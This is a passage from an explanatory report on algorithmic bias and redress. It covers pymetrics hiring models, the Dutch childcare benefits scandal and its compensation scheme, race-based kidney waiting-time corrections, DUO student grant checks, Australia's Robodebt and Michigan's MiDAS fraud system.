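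Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. If every model had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected all ten times. That figure is too low as a baseline because some models are stricter than others, but the researchers also found more total rejections than chance would predict. They compared this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. In that study, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

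The models also disadvantaged some groups repeatedly, although pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built. Across all jobs together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of about 90%, which is above the 80% that American regulators look for. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 80% by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

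This is the strongest field evidence for any of these lasting effects, since it comes from real decisions about job applicants. However, most people applied for only one job through pymetrics, and only 40% stated their race. The researchers also didn't assess whether the games predict job performance, so some of the people turned down everywhere may have been unsuitable for the jobs they chose. But they weren't unsuitable for every job, since each applicant received at least one recommendation when the researchers ran everyone through every model. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

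Part of the repetition comes from stored data. Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for any other job they applied for within 330 days, so someone who played badly because they were ill would be judged on that result for most of a year. Letting applicants play again would help, and so would having a person review anyone rejected by several models. Employers could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software didn't recommend, which would give those people a chance and show how often the software is wrong.

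One advantage of sharing a vendor is that a correction can reach all its customers at once. The vendor also holds the applications in one place, and its models always give the same answer for the same data. If pymetrics had found a biased model, it could have rerun the old applications through a corrected version and listed the people that version recommended, though they would still have needed an employer with a vacancy.

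## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its compensation scheme

Pymetrics could have found the people its models wrongly turned down by rerunning old applications, but the Dutch government has had no such quick way to find victims. Since 2020 it has been trying to find and compensate parents whom its tax office wrongly treated as fraudsters, some of them after a risk model flagged them. About 70,000 people have applied and the state has recognised 44,000 of them as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, an October 2026 interview with Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge.

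### From a risk score to a demand for everything

The tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which claims to check. The model scored applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Not being a Dutch citizen could raise the score. Nobody scrutinised the model's standards, and managers often ignored or shouted down staff who raised concerns, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit*.

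Nationality also counted outside the model. A parliamentary inquiry found in February 2024 that several government services had registered it as a risk factor, in breach of equal treatment rules. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had two nationalities. Someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality is a Dutch citizen, so a model that checks only whether an applicant is Dutch would not single that person out. The extra scrutiny probably came from some other rule or an official's own judgement.

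Checks that should have taken an honest parent an afternoon of paperwork ruined families because of how the tax office applied the repayment law. If a mother received €10,000 in benefit for one year and couldn't produce a receipt for €200 of her own share of the childcare bill, she owed the full €10,000 under the "all or nothing" approach. A proportionate rule would have cost her only a small part of the benefit. The tax office could also make the same demand for other years.

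Parents could go to court, but judges offered little protection. The inquiry found that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving the approach even after its disastrous consequences were known. The Council apologised to parents in 2021. The inquiry also blamed members of parliament, who had voted for bad laws, and newspapers, whose coverage of a 2013 fraud by Bulgarian gangs encouraged officials to be tougher.

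### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

The model was only part of the scandal, although NL Times attributed all of it to an algorithm. The tax office wrongly stopped benefits between 2004 and 2019, starting nine years before it introduced the model. It also selected parents in groups. Special teams investigated childminding agencies they suspected of fraud, and officials then stopped payments to the agencies' customers without looking at each family. A high score from the model didn't stop a benefit automatically, because an official had to do that.

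The compensation records can't show how many families the model selected, because the scheme doesn't depend on how a parent's file reached an official's desk. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, lists five signs that the tax office treated an individual parent with bias:

- It stopped the benefit without assessing the parent's case.
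- It demanded too wide a range of documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It noticed that information was missing but didn't ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A parent can meet any of these criteria whether a model, a colleague or a group investigation drew attention to her, so the figure of 44,000 recognised parents is not a count of people harmed by the algorithm. The figure of 11,000 people with two nationalities is not such a count either, because some of them may have passed their extra checks without losing anything.

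The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has come closest to officially finding discrimination in individual cases. By the end of 2025 it had ruled on 31 parents' complaints of racial discrimination. It found indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, in 27 of them, direct discrimination in one and none in three (Palmen 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the ministry's progress report). These rulings show that discrimination occurred, but parents who complain are not a representative sample, so the proportion can't be applied to all 44,000.

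The model's bias mainly affected which families the tax office pursued, while the severity of their treatment came from the law and the officials and judges who applied it. A model that treated Dutch and foreign applicants alike would have spread the checks more fairly, but every parent it flagged would still have faced a demand to repay the full benefit. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, the biased model would have done much less damage.

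### What families lost

In one family's case, the tax office demanded large sums back from a mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. When she couldn't pay, it deducted the money from her new childcare benefit and from her housing, healthcare and child benefits. Each deduction left her less able to pay the next demand. A court in The Hague called this a snowball effect that left the family in severe financial distress, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

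If officials decided that a parent's debt was due to intent or gross negligence, the parent could be refused a payment plan. Some parents lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. The tax office also gave other departments the details of people it had labelled as fraudsters.

Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. This figure doesn't show how many of the removals the scandal caused. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare these families with similar ones that had kept their benefits. Debt and eviction can contribute to a child's removal, but some of the families had other serious problems. Palmen distinguishes between families that lost control of their lives because of the scandal and families that had already lost it.

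### Thirty thousand euros, then a full assessment

The application deadline was the end of 2023, and 69,577 parents applied, including a few whom the ministry allowed to apply late. The state pays every parent it recognises as a victim at least €30,000. To pay this money early, officials ran a quick first test on each application. About 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised, failed this test and were recognised only later, in the full assessment.

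In the full assessment, a caseworker goes through the records year by year, writes down the parent's account and explains what happened. If the parent is a victim, the caseworker also apologises on the government's behalf. The award includes 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted, for distress. The distress payment runs until the date of the decision, so each year of delay adds €1,000 to the calculation. A parent who lost €8,000 and waited ten years for a decision is due €2,000 for damage and €10,000 for distress. Adding the €8,000 brings the total to €20,000, so she receives the €30,000 minimum instead.

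| Award after full assessment | Parents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 | 61% |
| €30,001–60,000 | 11,704 | 27% |
| €60,001–90,000 | 3,574 | 8% |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 | 4% |

The average was €40,418. The ministry had completed 1,607 assessments by April 2021 and needed until the end of 2025 to finish nearly all of them. For three in five recognised parents, the assessment led to the same €30,000 that the flat payment provides. It still helped the thousands whom the first test had missed, and parents seem to have valued the contact. In the third quarter of 2025, they rated the assessment 7.1 out of 10 and their caseworkers 8.2.

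The state also cancelled debts, so that parents wouldn't have to hand their compensation straight to creditors. It wrote off €1.06 billion that they owed to public bodies and paid €215.8 million in arrears to private creditors. Officials decide mainly by date. Public debts qualify if they arose before 2021, and private arrears if they arose between January 2006 and June 2021. Parents therefore don't have to prove that the scandal caused a particular unpaid bill. Student loans made up the largest part of the public debts cancelled by early 2024, at nearly €350 million. Money borrowed informally, for instance from relatives, doesn't qualify, because officials can rarely separate the overdue part from the rest of the loan.

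### Twenty thousand disputed victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents had never been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The scheme had accepted these parents because the tax office had apparently stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. But the tax office had records of sending such letters. Officials warned about this from the start, but successive state secretaries kept the records out of the assessments. Government auditors have since found the records reliable.

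The ministry first replied that it couldn't reach a conclusion without reassessing every file. In the July letter, Palmen called the newspaper's account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the records show only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent answered. A missing reply was never a ground for compensation by itself, and a parent may have suffered in several of the five ways at once. She refused to reopen the cases because that would mean hearing every parent's story again, and because parents had been promised they could keep the money.

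She shows that a posted letter doesn't prove fair treatment, but not that NRC's figure is wrong, and the ministry has no figure of its own. If the newspaper is right, almost half of the parents recognised as victims were false positives, and the state paid them at least €600 million. That would still be a smaller share than in the earlier hiring example, where 95% of the money went to people who had lost nothing.

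A scheme that pays people without proof will overpay some of them. A parent who lost her home years ago may have lost her papers too, and the state had already wrongly accused her once. Refusing her a second time would be much worse than paying €30,000 to someone who didn't need it. But the state chose to ignore records it already had, even though looking up a letter takes far less time than a full assessment. It could have used the records to pick out doubtful cases and then asked those parents what had happened. The ministry now uses them in objections and court cases, so a parent who challenges a decision faces evidence that it never used against parents who didn't.

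### Why further damage takes so long

Parents whose losses exceed the basic award of €30,000, such as those who lost a house or spent ten years out of work, can claim compensation for the further damage. More than 20,000 had done so by 1 June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 claims in all. It had settled 3,348 by the end of 2025.

At first a committee calculated each parent's actual losses. At its pace, handling the remaining parents' cases would have taken another ten to twenty years. In January 2025 an advisory commission recommended two simpler routes that would use the same list of standard amounts for different kinds of damage, according to a ministry letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament.

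One route is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where parents tell their story and staff work out the damage from it. The other is MijnHerstel, a website where parents list their losses themselves. Four out of five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three months and has a waiting list in some regions, while MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month. The ministry had hoped more parents would use the website, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Nobody has established why most parents choose SGH, but people whom an agency once judged from a file may prefer to talk to someone.

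SGH was supposed to reach 14,000 settlements in 2025 and managed just over 1,300. In September 2026 it was closing about 300 cases a month, but Palmen said it needed to close at least 675 a month to make every parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). SGH had about 7,250 pending claims in July, which would take about two years to clear at 300 a month, even if no more arrived. About 1,000 parents had signed up and then seen nothing happen.

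The €30,000 minimum payment falls far short of what the worst-affected parents lost. Of 1,411 settlements that SGH reached after its pilot phase, 926 were for more than €60,000 on top of that minimum. These parents aren't typical, because they had reason to think their losses were large.

Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, which the ministry began opening in the summer of 2026. It is meant for cases such as high medical costs, a lost home or a failed business. Parents have to make both the cause and the amount of the loss plausible, years after the event, because the ministry doesn't presume in these cases that the benefit problems caused it. A woman who lost her job in 2014 may have to show that she lost it because of debt collectors and not a reorganisation at her firm.

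### Children

The state also pays the children of recognised parents up to €10,000 each, depending on their age in July 2023. By the end of 2025 it had paid 115,368 of the 122,715 children it knew about. This part of the scheme has moved quickly because age is easy to check and nobody has to prove damage. Former partners can receive €10,000. Municipalities offer families help with housing, work, health care, family life and money, and a bill sent to parliament in October 2026 would keep that help available until at least 2030, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

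On 25 November 2026 the court in The Hague ruled that the state must also compensate one mother's children for their actual losses. The state had accepted liability to the mother and argued that the children's payments were enough. The judges agreed that liability to a parent doesn't automatically extend to her children, because the rules the tax office broke protect the person who applies for the benefit. But they found that the state had also breached a separate duty of care. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required the state to consider the children's interests, and it could have foreseen how eight years of demands would affect a family living on that income.

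Blik op nieuws reports that the judges called the case exceptional and warned that other children can't automatically rely on the ruling. The judges haven't set an amount because they don't yet know what the children lost. They urged both sides to settle. If other families have suffered as long and as badly, their children now have an argument for claiming more than the flat sum. Each claim would need an individual assessment, which the flat sum was meant to avoid.

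### Backlog and cost

Parents had filed 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, and 8,703 were still open. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least in part. When the ministry takes too long, parents can ask a judge to set a deadline, with a penalty for each breach. Judges had done so 17,937 times and the ministry had missed 14,083 of the deadlines, according to *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the government's written answers to members of parliament. The ministry had paid more than €59 million in penalties for late decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The ministry has been unable to hire the lawyers it needs, and penalties don't solve that problem.

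The compensation scheme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Basic awards made up €1.7 billion, or about a quarter. The rest went on cancelled debts, payments to children and former partners, compensation for further damage, municipal support and staff. The scheme had 2,320 full-time posts at the start of 2025. Its budget is now approaching €12 billion, or roughly €265,000 per recognised parent, although the money also helps their children and former partners. The Dutch Court of Audit's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) notes that repairing past mistakes takes many staff while the ministry also has to keep collecting taxes and paying benefits.

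The government still aims to finish the financial part of the scheme by the end of 2027, and Palmen doesn't want a delay. But the scheme will probably miss that date, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it couldn't give a number.

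The Dutch government could have paid €30,000 to every applicant without any test. Paying the 69,577 people who applied would have cost about €2.1 billion, and none of them would have waited years to learn whether they qualified. But an offer with no test would have attracted many more applicants, and parents with the largest losses would still have needed an assessment. The scheme was meant to combine a quick payment for all victims with a careful calculation for those who had lost more. If speed was the aim, it was a mistake to put nearly everyone through the slow stage. Paying the flat sum after a light check and assessing only those who asked for more would have required far fewer caseworkers, though the check would have had to be better than the one that missed 14,740 people.

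### What automation added to the problem

Most of these difficulties would arise after any mass injustice. Officials have to find people who have moved abroad, black out other people's details in files that can run to more than a thousand pages, and decide whether a debt ended a marriage. In October 2025 Palmen went to Britain to learn from its Post Office, Windrush and infected blood scandals. Only the Post Office scandal centred on faulty software. The Windrush scandal was about the immigration status of people from the Caribbean, and the infected blood scandal was about medical treatment.

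The model made it harder for parents to learn why the tax office had chosen them. A mother could see that her benefit had stopped, but not that her nationality had raised her score. The scheme avoids this problem by compensating unfair treatment whatever its cause, so parents who could never have proved discrimination still receive money. But a parent who receives an award still doesn't learn whether she was discriminated against. To find out, she has to complain to the human rights institute, and by the end of 2025 the tax office had received only 45 such complaints.

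Good records can also make redress easier. The ministry runs a separate scheme for people whom the tax office wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence over their housing, healthcare or child benefits. Nobody has to apply, because the ministry can identify these people from its own systems, and it had paid about 4,800 of them by the end of 2025. An agency that logged every risk score, and what its officials did next, could draw up a similar list of the people its model had flagged, though it would still have to find out what each person had lost.

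## What other compensation and correction programmes achieved

The Dutch ministry could look up names in its own systems when it repaid people it had wrongly accused over their housing, healthcare or child benefits. Four other programmes, in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, had better or worse records to work from. Between them, they had to give back time in the queue for a kidney, student grants, and money that governments had collected for debts or frauds that never existed.

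### Waiting time for a kidney

Healthy kidneys filter a waste compound called creatinine out of the blood. Measuring how fast they filter is difficult, so laboratories usually estimate it with a formula that uses the patient's creatinine level, age and sex. From 1999 the standard formulas also used race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that they raised the result for Black patients by 21% in the early version and 16% in a later one. The original developers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, which would affect their creatinine levels. A higher result means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment made Black patients look less ill than other people with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

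In the United States, an adult who isn't on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for the national waiting list. Its *eGFR Patient Notification Letter* (2023) compares two 60-year-old men who both have a creatinine level of 3.3. The man who isn't Black has an estimate of 19.2, so his waiting time can start. The Black man's estimate is 21% higher, at 23.3, so his can't. With the later formula's 16% increase, his estimate would have been about 22.3, still too high. With the 21% increase, his waiting time couldn't start until his unadjusted result fell to about 16.5.

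The adjusted formula was more accurate for some patients and less accurate for others. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) compared adjusted and unadjusted estimates with direct measurements in Black adults with kidney disease. Among people whose true filtration rate was between 40 and 45, the adjusted estimates were right on average, and the unadjusted ones were about 6 points too low. But among people between 20 and 25, who were close to qualifying for a transplant, the adjusted estimates were 5.1 points too high and the unadjusted ones 1.3 points too high. Among the 1,616 people whose adjusted estimates were at least 20 when they joined the study, the median time for the estimate to fall below 20 was 1.9 years longer with the adjustment than without it.

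This bias was already visible, because the formula was public and many laboratories printed two results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. After doctors and other scholars began to question the use of race in medicine, two professional bodies set up a task force, which recommended a race-free formula in 2021. OPTN's ban on race-based results took effect in July 2022. That corrected the system for new patients, but Black patients already on the list still had start dates that were too late. "You can't just leave them behind," said Martha Pavlakis, a former chair of the network's kidney committee, in PBS's *A racially biased test kept thousands of Black people*.

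From January 2023, OPTN therefore gave every kidney transplant programme a year to search for its Black patients' old test results. If a race-free calculation showed that a patient had reached the cut-off of 20 earlier, the hospital had to apply to backdate the start of that patient's waiting time. This resembles rescoring a rejected job applicant with a fair model, but it is much easier because the formula and the cut-off determine who would have qualified, and giving one patient an earlier start date doesn't use up a place that another patient needs.

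Jazmin Evans, a doctoral student in Philadelphia, joined the kidney transplant waiting list in April 2019. Her hospital later found old test results showing that she should have qualified in September 2015. It credited her with three and a half more years of waiting time, and she received a kidney in July 2023. The credit could not undo the dialysis she had already been through, which took nine hours a night.

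### Who gained time and who didn't

*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) records that by the end of the first year, hospitals had obtained waiting-time credit for 13,528 patients, and all 230 active programmes had declared their reviews complete. By June 2025, the number of patients had reached 21,119. They gained a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to *Wait-time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (HealthDay, 2026). *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of these patients had received a kidney.

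Many of those 7,484 would eventually have received a kidney without the credit, so the figure overstates what the programme achieved. The study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which both articles describe, is a better guide. They found that the transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the rule took effect, then declined slowly at the same pace as the rate for other patients. The rule did not significantly change the rate for other patients.

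A kidney can go to only one patient, so moving some people up the queue moves others down. A growing supply of kidneys softened this effect. American hospitals performed 49,296 kidney transplants in the two years before the July 2022 ban and 54,621 in the two years after it, according to Li (2024), *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*. Black patients' share rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. White patients' share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%, although they received 845 more kidneys than before. These figures reflect the ban, the extra waiting time and anything else that changed in those years.

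Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had lost no time to the formula, because doctors diagnosed their disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others probably lost years but couldn't prove it. According to the federal health agency HRSA, OPTN doesn't record which formula hospitals used for each patient, so staff had to ask family doctors, kidney specialists and dialysis units for tests that were sometimes many years old. They often worked on this after hours and at weekends.

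Obayemi and colleagues followed the search at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. OPTN's operator had identified 274 Black patients there whose records the hospital should check.

| Result of the search | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record | 104 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
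| Had died | 9 |

The hospital can't tell how many of the 104 would have qualified earlier. Some may never have been tested at the right time, and others may have been tested at a clinic whose records Northwestern couldn't see. At two other hospitals, 26% and 54% of patients gained time, and Obayemi and colleagues suspect that such differences partly reflect how thoroughly each hospital searched for old results. They also cite reports that some clinics erased old results calculated with race, perhaps to clean up their records, and so destroyed evidence their patients needed.

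The waiting-time credit came too late for 35 of the 274, who had died or left the list. It also couldn't help the 26 who already had a kidney, however long the formula had kept them on dialysis. The programme can't help anyone who died before a doctor referred them for a transplant, and it pays no money. Some patients have gone to court. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's claim over his delayed transplant go ahead. *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that another federal judge was considering whether to allow a nationwide class action.

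OPTN tightened its rules in 2025 to require hospitals to record which sources they search and to tell each patient whether they found evidence and whether the network accepted it. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) reports that some hospitals may not have been telling patients the outcome. Patients who know that their hospital found nothing can look for the missing test themselves.

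### Students who lived near their parents

Dutch students who live away from home receive a larger grant than those who live with their parents (now about €2,300 a year more). To catch students who claimed the larger grant while living at home, the student finance agency, DUO, gave students risk scores and sent inspectors to visit some of them. The score did not directly use migration background, but living close to one's parents raised it, and students with a migration background tend to live closer, as Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* explains.

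Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* cites national statistics showing that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others, even when their risk scores were low. Someone must have chosen those students by means other than the score, so changing the score alone would not have ended the discrimination.

DUO could have seen the pattern in its own court cases. It lost a quarter of the cases over these penalties, and 97% of the students involved in such cases had a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. The government then hired the consulting firm PwC to investigate, PwC confirmed the pattern, and the education minister apologised in March 2024, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against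 students with diverse background* (2024).

These early investigations lacked firm data on students' origins and relied on surnames and estimates. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied totals for more than 300,000 students, according to a timeline in Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*. Auditors could therefore measure the gap without DUO having to record each student's background. Organisations that lack group labels could ask for similar help, at least in countries whose statistics office holds the data.

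In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. Two weeks later the government announced that it would repay every fine and reclaimed grant since 2012. About 10,000 students will receive a total of €47 million, an average of €4,700 each, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). Administrative costs bring the budget to €61 million. The first repayments followed in early 2025, less than two years after the journalists' report.

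DUO could move fairly quickly because it knew whom it had fined and how much each had paid. It also didn't have to decide who had suffered discrimination, since every student who had paid a penalty gets the money back, whatever their background and whether or not they lived at home.

A second scheme, announced in April 2026, is meant to compensate students for damage from the penalties and visits. The 10,000 students who lost money can each accept €2,000, and another 12,000 whom inspectors visited without financial consequences can each accept €500. If they all accepted, the payments would total €26 million. The government has set aside €80 million, half of it for administration. Students who think they lost more can ask for an individual assessment instead, which is partly why the work may last until 2030.

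DUO can't find everyone, though. Its trial checks between 2009 and 2012 included 4,000 home visits, and about 1,000 of the students visited probably had their grants cut. DUO has poor records of who they were, so they have to come forward themselves. A graduate who paid what DUO demanded in 2010 may not know that the checks were discriminatory or that there is anything to claim.

### Australia's averaged incomes

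Robodebt in Australia calculated debts by an unlawful method, and MiDAS in Michigan wrongly accused people of fraud. Neither was proven to have discriminated against a group, but both are relevant to redress because the governments had to find and repay large numbers of people whom an automated system had wronged. In one respect this was easier than repairing bias, since they didn't have to work out how the system would have treated someone from another group.

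Australia's welfare agency bases each fortnight's unemployment benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. Under Robodebt, the agency took people's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26 and, unless people supplied payslips or other proof, assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and has no income for the other 13 fortnights. She claims benefit only while she is out of work and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The agency averages her annual earnings of A$26,000 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$50. It therefore decides that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850. She did nothing wrong, and the agency used accurate figures,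 but it wrongly assumed that her pay was the same every fortnight.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone couldn't justify a debt. It cancelled debts and refunded what people had paid, mostly in late 2020. A class action settlement of A$112 million followed and was paid in September 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes these payments as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money. People who had repaid more and waited longer for a refund got larger payments.

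Interest compensates people for being without their money, but not for illness or the fear of debt collectors. In 2023 a Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, linked the scheme to at least three suicides. It also found that some senior officials had known Robodebt was probably unlawful and had covered this up, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. Two members of the class action appealed against the first settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to pay more.

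The Federal Court approved the new A$475 million settlement on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 450,000 people had joined the class action, and the government had already cancelled A$1.76 billion in debts, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. If the money were split equally among them, each person would receive about A$1,060 from the new settlement and less than A$250 from the 2022 one. The government will also pay up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for the appeal's legal costs (SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*).

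The law firm in charge expected to start paying before the end of 2026. Ministers promised to exempt the payments from tax, income tests and rules for recovering compensation, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without these exemptions, the welfare agency would have counted the compensation as income, and victims who still relied on benefits could have lost part of them.

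Not everyone with a Robodebt bill qualified for the settlements. For the first, the agency sorted debts into categories and paid for only some of them. For the second, people had to register. The agency could use its debt records to make refunds without searching for victims, but people who have moved or no longer open its letters can easily miss a registration deadline.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

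Michigan's computer system for unemployment benefits, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions before it added large penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The agency reviewed 22,427 of these automatic accusations and found that 93% were wrong. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) acknowledges, in its account of a lawsuit by people who were accused, that the state had already taken wages, tax refunds and other assets from some of them without first giving them a fair hearing.

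The claimants sued Michigan in 2015. The state fought the case for seven years before agreeing to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, about 3,000 people share the money and get back more than the state took from them. The average is roughly $6,700 per person before lawyers' fees.

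By the agency's first estimate, MiDAS had affected upwards of 40,000 people. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge congratulated the lawyers on a full settlement for everyone they could represent within limits set by the state's Supreme Court. The roughly 37,000 people outside the settlement weren't all left with a loss. Some may never have paid anything, and others may have got their money back another way. Although the agency had made the accusations automatically, people who qualified for the settlement had to register and file a claim to get their money back. The deadline was mid-April 2023, eight to ten years after the accusations, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023).

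### The programmes compared

| | Kidney list | DUO | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the fault came out | Doctors and scholars questioned a public formula | Journalists, after lost court cases | Legal challenges | Lawsuit and agency review |
| How people were found | Hospitals searched old tests | Records of penalties | Debt records, then registration | Registration and claim forms |
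| What they got | Median 1.7 years of waiting time | Penalties repaid, then up to €2,000 as standard | Refunds, interest, then compensation | Money repaid, plus extra |
| How long it took | One year for the first review | Under two years to first repayments, up to seven in all | About a year to most refunds, seven to the latest settlement | Over eight years |
| Cost | Hospital staff's time | €141 million set aside | Over A$2.3 billion, including cancelled debts | $20 million |
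| Who missed out | People without old tests, and those who died or already had a kidney | Many students from the 2009–2012 trials | People with ineligible debts or who didn't register | People outside the class or who missed the deadline |

Redress went better when the organisation's records identified everyone affected, it could calculate each loss by a rule, and it could still give back what people had lost. A DUO fine meets all three conditions. The agency knows who paid and how much, and in 2025 it could still refund a fine paid in 2015.

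Comparing people within one programme is a better test of this pattern than comparing programmes, because the countries, laws and sums differ so much. At Northwestern, patients gained years if they had old laboratory results and nothing if they didn't. DUO could list the students it penalised from 2012 onwards but has to wait for those from the earlier trials to come forward. Robodebt's victims mostly got their refunds within about a year of the government's concession in court, but the Federal Court did not approve their compensation for the wider harm, which no debt record could measure, until June 2026.

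Michigan is an exception because its settlement took more than eight years, even though the state had a record of each accusation, knew what it had collected and could have returned the money at any time. Good records make quick redress possible, but someone still has to decide to provide it or force the organisation to. Michigan's claimants had to win redress in court, whereas OPTN could order every transplant programme in the country to review its list and did so within six months of banning the old formula.

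An organisation can also set payments by a simple rule when it can't calculate each person's loss. The Dutch childcare benefits scheme paid victims' children according to their age, and DUO similarly set a flat €2,000 per student rather than estimating individual damage. The government accepts that some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because that costs less than years of individual assessments. But the organisation still needs a list of people to pay, and a flat sum can undercompensate anyone who lost a great deal.

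Five programmes, including the childcare scheme, are too few to establish a general rule. They also aren't typical, because governments and hospitals rarely start a compensation programme when they don't know whom to compensate, so the comparison leaves out the worst failures.

Job advertisements are the clearest example. If a platform shows a vacancy mainly to men, the women who never saw it don't know it existed. The platform may know who saw the advertisement, but not which of the others would have applied and been hired, so nobody can calculate what each woman lost. By the time an auditor finds the bias, the employer has filled the job.

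Rejected job applicants are easier to identify, because the employer has a list of names. But the list doesn't show which of them a fair system would have hired, and someone else now has the job. The employer could invite a few of them to apply for its next vacancy, but testing the system before it rejected anyone would have helped the rest far more.

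## Can people prove discrimination by an automated system?

The people Michigan falsely accused of fraud at least knew about the accusation. A rejected job applicant usually gets a short email or no reply, and can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision. To win a discrimination case, the applicant has to find out that the employer used an automated system, learn how it treated other people, and work out whether to blame the employer or the company that built it. American workers also normally have only 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency, to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work.

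### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate treatment is hard to prove when a model never received anyone's race or sex, because the claimant usually has to show that the employer meant to discriminate. Most claims about automated systems therefore allege disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, divides such a claim into three steps.

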